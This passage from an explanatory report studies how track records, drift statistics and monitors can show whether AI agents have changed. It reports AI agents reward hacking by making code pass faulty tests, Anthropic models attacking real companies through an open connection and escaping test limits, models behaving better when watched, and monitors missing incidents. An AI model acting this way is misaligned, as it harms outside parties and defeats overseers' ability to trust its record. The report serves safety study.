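The agencies reply that reversals are costly. Many funds may hold only bonds above a certain rating, so a downgrade can force them to sell. If the agency restores the rating three months later, the funds have sold at a low price unnecessarily. Some loan contracts also require early repayment after a downgrade, so a mistaken downgrade can itself cause the borrower to default.

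The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 shows how harmful this caution can be. On October 16, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Its share price fell from about $34 that day to about $4 on November 27. The three major agencies lowered Enron's rating in steps but kept it at investment grade, the range for relatively safe debt, until November 28. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

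The agencies had some reason to hesitate. A smaller rival, Dynegy, had agreed to buy Enron, and a downgrade below investment grade would have made billions of dollars of debt fall due early. But investors who relied on the rating got four days' warning before Enron went bankrupt. People remember this case because waiting turned out badly. Hardly anyone notices when an agency waits and the company recovers, so one collapse can't show whether waiting is wrong on average.

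The refund shop could be similarly cautious by acting only after two bad blocks in a row. With blocks of 200 refunds and a limit of three errors, false alarms would fall from one every 2,500 refunds to about one every 34,000. If the error rate jumped to 5% at the start of a block, the shop would detect the change after 400 refunds instead of 200, and the agent would make about ten more wrong payments.

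That is a poor way to deal with noise, since CUSUM with a threshold of 7.4 gives only one false alarm per 100,000 refunds and detects the same jump after about 100 refunds. Caution makes more sense when the change is real but temporary. If the agent makes more errors during every holiday rush and then recovers, the shop may prefer to review more refunds during the rush rather than change the agent's permissions twice each December.

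### When the outputs look stable

Banks also check whether the people they now score resemble the people on whom they built the score. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). A bank sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share in the baseline, e, with its share in recent data, a:

PSI = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change that deserves a closer look, and anything higher means a large change. Some banks use 0.2 instead of 0.25. These thresholds don't correspond to a fixed false-alarm rate.

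Suppose the refund shop sorts refunds by amount:

| Refund amount | Baseline share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| $50 to $200 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| Over $200 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

The share of large refunds has doubled, but the index still indicates little change. The index is even less suited to rare errors. If the shop sorts refunds into correct and wrong, a rise in errors from 0.5% to 5% gives a PSI of 0.106, which barely counts as a moderate change. A rise to 4%, eight times the old rate, gives 0.074.

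Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten equally common groups and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.05 for a recent sample of 200 actions and about 0.2 for a sample of 50. A shop that checked after every 50 refunds would often see a "moderate" change in an agent that had not changed. The usual limits suit banks with thousands of applications better than they suit a short window of agent actions.

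A more basic objection is that the outputs may not change even when the agent does. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves 73% of credit applications both before and after a change, but for different reasons. If it used to check income and now relies on a confident tone in the application, the approval rate may stay the same until applicants learn to write confidently.

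One proposal is to monitor the agent's chain of thought. For the riskiest agents, a company first collects at least 500 approved examples of reasoning. An embedding model turns each example into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the baseline. The monitor measures the angle between that baseline and the average for recent runs (the test used 100). If the gap is moderately large, a sample of the reasoning goes to a person. If the gap is more than 1.5 times the threshold or persists too long, the agent is taken out of service.

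The threshold has to allow for the size of both samples. Narayanan and Nagaraj show that a common shortcut, splitting the 500 examples in half and comparing the halves, sets the threshold far too low because the average of 100 runs is noisier than the average of 250. With that threshold, the monitor flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the riskiest group, although the intended rate was 5%. Resampling groups of 500 and 100 corrected the problem.

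With the corrected threshold, the monitor flagged all seven changed agents in a test and none of the ten unchanged ones. The researchers used artificial lists of numbers instead of language models and gave the changed agents a large shift, 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The test therefore shows that the calculation works, but not that real changes in reasoning look like these shifts.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A change in the reasoning therefore warrants review but doesn't prove a fault, and stable reasoning doesn't prove that the agent is unchanged. The shop can test the suspected reason directly by sending the refund agent the same request twice, once politely and once angrily, and checking whether the amount changes.

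### Where the comparison with borrowers fails

People's circumstances can change suddenly, but a borrower's habits and income usually carry over from one year to the next, which is why a seven-year-old default is still informative. An AI agent can lose that continuity within hours, because an update can replace its model while the name stays the same.

A lender also has far less evidence about each borrower than the shop has about its agent. A borrower with one card makes 84 monthly payments in seven years, while an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day produces as many marks in about two hours. Lenders make up for this by learning from millions of other borrowers which patterns tend to come before a default. The shop, however, may have seen only one or two real changes in its agent's behaviour, so it has much less evidence than lenders do about what comes before such a change.

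Lenders also know when a borrower has missed a payment, because the money has not arrived, but the shop may never learn that a refund was wrong, because customers who get too much usually have no reason to complain. If the agent's error rate is 5%, half of its errors are overpayments, and the shop learns of errors only when underpaid customers complain, its log will show an error rate of at most 2.5%.

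## What can a clean record prove about rare or untested failures?

The refund agent's log contains 50 errors, enough to estimate how often the agent gets a refund wrong. The log may contain no cases of worse failures, such as sending a customer's bank details to a stranger. A count of zero is still evidence, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much it proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose every action has the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that n actions in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

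(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 refunds without a leak, the bound is 0.03%, or one leak in about 3,300 refunds. At 1,000 refunds a day, that record took ten days to build, and it can't rule out a leak every three or four days. The shop would need three million clean refunds, or more than eight years' worth, to lower the bound to one in a million.

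The rule gives only the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with having seen no failures. The true rate may be far below that bound, or zero.

### Ten million trajectories without a top-level alert

OpenAI's monitor raised no top-severity alert on real work in tens of millions of trajectories. If we conservatively count 10 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three such failures per 10 million trajectories. This bound assumes that the monitor catches every such failure and that the trajectories are independent.

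If the monitor catches only a share s of failures, the chance that a trajectory both fails and triggers an alert is s × p. The absence of alerts puts an upper bound of 3/n on that product, so the upper bound on p is 3/(s × n).

| Assumption | Upper bound on failures per 10 million trajectories |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches every case | 3 |
| It catches half | 6 |
| It catches 1% | 300 |
| It catches every case, but trajectories go right or wrong in groups of 1,000 | 3,000 |

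A monitor that misses half of the failures only doubles the bound on the failure rate. But someone has to show that it catches the other half, and OpenAI said it could not yet state its monitor's miss rate with confidence. Planting failures can help estimate that rate. If a monitor catches five out of five planted failures, its catch rate is at least 55% with 95% confidence, provided that the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

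The last row of the table shows why independence matters more. If 1,000 trajectories cover the same task with the same tools, and they either all fail or all succeed, they count as one observation. Ten million trajectories in groups like this count as 10,000 observations.

When a failure depends on the model version, the record is even smaller, because each version counts as only one observation. If a company has released 20 versions and none had a certain fault, then by the exact form of the rule, up to 14% of future versions could have it. This limit is the same whether each version handled a thousand tasks or a billion.

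### Operating experience as safety evidence

Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before anyone deployed AI agents. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical aircraft system fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test for that long.

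They also worked out what someone with no strong prior opinion about the failure rate should predict from a clean record. After n clean actions, the chance that the next m are also clean is about n/(n + m). After 10,000 clean refunds, the chance of no leak is about 91% over the next 1,000, 50% over the next 10,000 and 9% over the next 100,000. To justify a much higher chance, the shop needs evidence from outside the log, such as proof that the agent has no tool that can send bank details.

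*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies similar arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's actual fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

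AI agents accumulate experience much faster. The company with 1,000 refund agents would reach 275 million refunds in nine months. But all those refunds may come from one model under one returns policy, and the model may not stay in service that long.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) are more hopeful in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. They formalise the common practice of using a system on a small scale, then using it more after a stretch without accidents. They show that this is sound in the right circumstances and justifies modest but useful confidence.

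A simplified version of the argument starts with some confidence θ, gained before deployment, that the agent will never leak. The shop then assumes the worst about the remaining possibility, namely that the agent leaks at whatever rate q makes the next m refunds most dangerous. Writing x for the chance (1 − q)^n that such an agent would have survived n refunds, the chance of a leak in the next m is:

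(1 − θ) × x × (1 − x^(m/n)) / (θ + (1 − θ) × x)

The worst q is neither very high nor very low. A leaky agent would probably have leaked already, and one that hardly ever leaks is not much of a danger. After 10,000 clean refunds, the worst cases are:

| Next refunds | Chance of a leak, θ = 90% | Chance of a leak, θ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 7.3% | 40% |

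Without the clean record, the worst case in the first column would be 10% throughout. The record therefore improves the worst case a lot for the near future but only a little for the distant future, which is a good reason to expand an agent's use in steps.

If θ is zero, the formula gives no protection, because it can't rule out that the agent fails often and has been lucky so far. The result also requires that the chance of failure stay the same or fall. An update or a new kind of customer can suddenly raise that chance, and the 10,000 clean refunds would not reveal the change.

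### Records from the wrong conditions

Suppose 9,900 of the agent's clean refunds were below $200 and 100 were above. The bound on the overall failure rate is still 0.03%, but for large refunds it is 3%, because only the 100 large ones are direct evidence. If the agent has never handled a refund above $5,000, the record gives no bound for refunds that large.

Amounts are easy to sort, but other conditions may matter just as much without anyone thinking to record them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found one such condition in the work of an agent's teammates.

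Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

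Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. An estimate based on the agents' solo record would have been far too low for agents that saw an accepted cheat.

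An even smaller change was to add one sentence to the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With no teammate's work in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Catching the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

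The effect also continued after the exposure ended. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. A monitor could therefore treat the first time an agent sees an accepted cheat as a possible change point, and a restart as a partial fix.

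In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the 94% is weak evidence of how often this happens in real use. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But the automatic check is realistic, and it is worrying for anyone who keeps a track record because it marked the cheats as accepted. A log of those marks would have shown the agents getting better as the cheating spread.

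The model Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. At 95% confidence, its cheating rate in that setting could still be as high as 3.5%. Most of Vaid's experiments ran 14 problems six times each. If the outcome depends mainly on the problem, the 84 cases provide only about as much evidence as 14 independent ones, and the rate could be as high as 19%.

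### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had attacked real companies under conditions its tests had never covered. The attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

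Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in July. That review had missed some runs with internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of all four, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe.

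In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

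Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably never combined a hacking task with an open connection, so they could not have contained this failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The two figures count different things, but they differ so much mostly because of the choice of denominator.

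Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time.

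Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. That is plausible, but in simulated software and data engineering tasks, Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in none of its runs.

An earlier choice shows how little a general test score can reveal about a rare condition. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward stopping when a task is impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

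The incidents also provide a rare check on a monitor's catch rate. Anthropic ran the monitor that reviews its internal logs on three of the incidents and found that it would probably have missed the worst one, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. It would have flagged the other two, but one of them only because the model remarked on the harm. Catching two out of three is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

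### When good behaviour depends on being observed

All the bounds so far assume that an agent acts the same way whether or not it finds signs of monitoring. Suppose one agent is always reliable, and another is reliable only when it finds such signs. Both would produce the same clean log under obvious monitoring, so even a log of ten million actions gives no evidence about which agent produced it.

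If an agent behaves differently when it recognises monitoring, only the monitored actions where it fails to recognise it show how the agent acts unwatched. If it recognises monitoring in 99% of cases, 10,000 monitored actions include only about 100 of these, so a clean record bounds its failure rate in unwatched work at 3% rather than 0.03%.

Some evidence supports this concern. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily if it had been told that no outside observer would see the answers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

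Observation can also bias a record in the other direction. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might act better in a setting that seemed real, so the 30% could overstate the danger. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result generalizes.

One reply is that a clean monitored record is enough if the monitoring never stops, because an agent that behaves well whenever it is watched will then always behave well. The argument fails if the shop uses the record as a reason to watch less, which most shops would like to do.

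A better reply is that the shop can pick refunds for review at random, say one in ten, after the agent has finished. While handling a refund, the agent then has no way to detect whether it will be reviewed, so the reviewed refunds are a fair sample of the unreviewed ones. If 1,000 reviewed refunds contain no leak, the bound of 0.3% applies to reviewed and unreviewed refunds alike. A varied record also helps, because a hidden weakness would have to go unnoticed across many customers, amounts, tools and times of day.

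This reply seems right for ordinary failures, and it preserves much of the value of a long record. It is weaker for an agent that treats one rare opportunity differently from everything else, since a random sample of everyday refunds contains no such opportunity. Realistic tests can create one, but they only help if the agent can't tell them from real work. Such tests may be getting harder to build. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let AISI catch undesirable behaviour in new models, and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected.

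### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Anthropic had to make this kind of argument about its own models in an August 2026 report on how likely they were to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the risk rating had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition.

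Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on more than a clean record. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known problems is low, and that a severe unknown problem affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training and an alignment assessment of the models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

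The objection about versions applies to the support from earlier models. Even with 20 clean predecessors, the upper bound on the next model's chance of failure would be 14%, and Mythos 5 turned out to be an outlier on the behaviours behind the incidents.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

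They thought the evidence about alignment itself was much too thin and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the formula above, their doubts were about s, and a large n proves little without a good estimate of s.

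Unlike an argument from good behaviour, an argument from limited capability doesn't depend on whether the model behaves differently when watched. A model could still hide what it can do, which is why Anthropic argues separately against covert capabilities. The capability argument also stops holding sooner. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, its clean record provides almost no evidence about the safety of a more capable successor.

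Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though they say Anthropic made no redactions and their conclusions did not change. METR has a separate agreement for the cybersecurity incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it considers necessary.

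## How do people and AI reviewers weigh a record against a fresh failure?

People and language models that review an agent's work weigh its past record without a formula. They usually decide how closely to check the next action based on how the agent has done so far. Their marks go into the log, so any bias they have also affects detectors that rely on the log.

### Approving more with experience

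Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt they see. Anthropic put the share at 93% when it introduced auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. It didn't explain in either post how it counted, so the difference may not be a real increase.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 were dangerous. Stronger evidence of carelessness comes from Anthropic's test, in which people caught planted dangerous commands less often as a session went on.

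Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a longer period. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions also become more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

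Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve every step can refuse a bad command at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the rise is evidence against the idea that users stop watching as they gain experience.

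But users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The data also fit other explanations. Claude Code's default at the time was manual approval, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session. The study doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes each group let through, so it can't distinguish complacency from a change of method.

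Code reviewers show a similar trend. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. On average, they approved 30.5% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Approval rose gradually, and their comments stayed about as specific and varied as before. The reviews date from January to July 2025, when coding agents were improving quickly, so the later changes may have deserved more approvals.

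### Errors that people can see

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes visibly failed those checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often overlooked the defects that the checks had missed, while feeling confident, because they ran only generic checks themselves or misread the evidence.

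In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described the effect of a good record: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled checking more carefully after the AI invented a citation. The interviews did not establish how long this extra care lasts.

People also need to learn when an adviser was wrong in order to judge its record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the unhelpful adviser was no less persuasive than the helpful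 one.

Trust in the AI adviser tended to start high, rather than build up through good advice, and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. It can fall too far. Dietvorst and colleagues called people's tendency to abandon a computer's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still better than the alternative, "algorithm aversion". Jones and colleagues note that other experiments have found people too trusting of computers, so the refund shop has no single human bias to correct.

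An employee who reviews refunds is often in the position of the participants without feedback, because corrections come late or not at all.

Careless approval can also distort the record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how a tired overseer approves plans quickly and a developer then counts those approvals as successes. Suppose the shop's only record of errors comes from an employee who catches 17% of wrong refunds at first and 5% later, as the testers did with the planted commands. If the agent's true error rate meanwhile rises tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, the logged rate only about triples, from 0.085% to 0.25%.

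### A game in which checking costs a coin

Language models also check a partner less when it has a good record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents escape if one of them volunteers the correct four-part password. Each agent gets one part by solving its own arithmetic puzzle. In each round, an agent can pay one coin to check a teammate's puzzle, volunteer a password, or pass. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

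Three of the agents ran on the model Chen was testing. The fourth, D, followed a script that set which games it would answer wrongly. The others never saw D's wrong answers directly and had to infer them from conflicting answers to D's puzzle or from the death of an agent that had volunteered a password.

Some models check more than others even with no history. Chen therefore compared each model, which carried a running summary from game to game, with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Chen treated any reduction in checking below the memoryless version's level as trust.

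| Checks per game | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable D, the four larger models cut their checking by about 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checking by less, and the small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance.

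D lost some or all of that trust with most models after a single failure in the first game. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked about as often as if it had no memory. Sonnet was an exception and checked no more often than it did with a partner that was always right.

The models also differed in which agents they checked. After that first failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also focused on D. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

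Chen found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Checking of a partner with a clean record fell within a few games, while a partner that failed at the start regained trust gradually, and usually not fully within the 11 games. This slow recovery is not necessarily a bias, because the Beta-Bernoulli model also predicts it. If the model starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a clean partner's estimated error rate falls to 10% after eight games. A partner that fails once at the start then needs 17 good games to reach the same estimate.

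### Two failures together or apart

Chen's more surprising result is that making D fail twice in a row early in the run kept suspicion on it longer than spacing the two failures apart. The table shows this for the two Claude models. Its last column gives the average error rate that the same Beta-Bernoulli count would assign to D over the same games in which Chen measured the checks.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus's checks aimed at D | Sonnet's checks aimed at D | Average estimate from counting |
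|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% | 42% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% | 39% |

A reviewer that counted evidence would treat failures in games 1 and 2 almost the same as failures in games 1 and 5. Both records end with two failures in 11 games, which gives an estimated failure rate of 23%. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the failures in games 1 and 5 would weigh about 20% more at the end of the run, because one of them is more recent. But Sonnet directed more than twice as large a share of its checks at D after failures in games 1 and 2 as it did after failures in games 1 and 5.

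Chen suggests that the models store trust as a compressed story, and that two failures in a row usually fit the story that D is unreliable better than two scattered ones do. Alternatively, consecutive failures may have been easier to trace to D, since the agents had to infer its mistakes.

Adjacent early failures changed where the checks went but hardly changed their number, which was about 2.2 per game for Opus and 2.1 for Sonnet in both cases. Opus checked D less often when the adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5 than when the failures were spread apart, partly because three of the measured games came before D had failed at all.

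Whether a good start protected D depended on the model. In the last three games, D drew 39% of Opus's checks if it had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% if it had failed in games 1 and 2. The other two models checked D more after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 2 (92% versus 82% of checks for GPT-5.1, and 43% versus 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Chen reads this reversal as lasting suspicion of a partner that breaks an established record, but the failures in games 4 and 5 were also more recent, which could explain it just as well.

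These results come from a small experiment, in which Chen ran each failure schedule ten times per model and the schedule without failures five times. The puzzles used one- and two-digit arithmetic, and D's script did not react to what the others did. Three good games are a very short record compared with 10,000 refunds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, scored worst in every schedule, but the game kills agents for indecision, so heavy checking was bound to score badly.

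### Noticing a failure and overreacting to it

Newer models seem to read a partner's record well. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most of the models tested used past interactions to identify the most reliable of several peers more than 90% of the time on one standard set of questions. In an experiment in Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), the stronger models relied on an individual's own record when it conflicted with the group's behaviour.

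AI models are less good at deciding how to act on a record. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row about relying on, checking or helping a partner. The scenarios state every probability and cost, so the best choice at each step can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%.

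Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed only in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. Sonnet was right about whether to change its decision between the two histories in all 36 pairs, but both decisions were the best available in only 86% of pairs. In one pair, the best response to a partner's failure was a contract that paid for performance, but Sonnet chose that contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

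Most models also bought unnecessary tests. Sonnet bought one in 29 of 32 scenarios where it was best not to test the partner. Across all seven models, more than half of the unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision.

Some models trust a source whose record should disqualify it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted their answers towards a predictor's advice even when they were told in the prompt that the predictor was never right.

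### An AI judge that can see the history

The most direct test of a monitor would be to show a language-model judge the same agent action twice, once after a good track record and once after a bad one. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this while changing only the agent's own record, though several come close.

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models to judge code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts on other items. In some runs, 90% of those verdicts were "yes", and in others 90% were "no". The history moved the new verdict towards the majority by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items the model was already unsure about, and a mostly negative history had about 1.5 times the effect of a mostly positive one.

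Five earlier verdicts had the same effect as 50, and their position in the conversation made no difference. A model that weighed evidence about a source would normally be more confident after 50 cases than after five, so this looks more like repeating the pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain because about 7% of the answers were unusable, and under the least favourable assumption about them the effect would almost disappear.

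The earlier verdicts in Temkit's test were about different items, but a judge may also see an old score for the item it is judging. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seeing such a score shifts the judge's new score towards the old one. This can happen when a monitor rechecks a refund and the first score is still in the text it reads.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested refund and claims decisions like the shop's. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed the model three similar past cases with each one. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the same request by 42 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rise was 33 points.

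In one example, a customer had bought a game nine days earlier and played it for three hours before an update removed an advertised online mode. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases were denials and in all six when they were approvals.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek's approval of the new request was 26 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside the deserving ones. Past decisions had much less influence when the cases resembled a different request, and almost none on requests that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no past cases. A reviewer is therefore most likely to repeat a wrong mark in the shop's log when the new refund request is a close call and resembles the logged case.

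Scientific peer review comes closest to the missing test, because referees can be shown the same manuscript under different names. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a field experiment in which 65% of human referees recommended rejection when they saw only an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when they saw only a Nobel laureate's. The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. The same paper found that authors' standing did not explain the scores its model gave, but *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites simulations in which language models favoured prominent authors and those with more publications.

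A judge can reasonably give the record some weight when it can't tell whether an action is wrong. Suppose a refund has an oddity that is ten times as common among wrong refunds as among correct ones. The chance that this refund is wrong is about 5% if the agent's error rate is 0.5%, and about 34% if the error rate is 5%.

But marks from a judge that reasons this way partly repeat the old record. If the shop logs those marks as new evidence, it counts the record twice, and an agent with a good history gets the benefit of the doubt on the refunds that might have revealed a change.

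The shop could run the missing test on its own judge by having it review the same borderline refunds twice, once with a good history attached and once with a bad one. If the judge normally fails about half of them, detecting a shift of five percentage points would take about 1,600 verdicts with each history.
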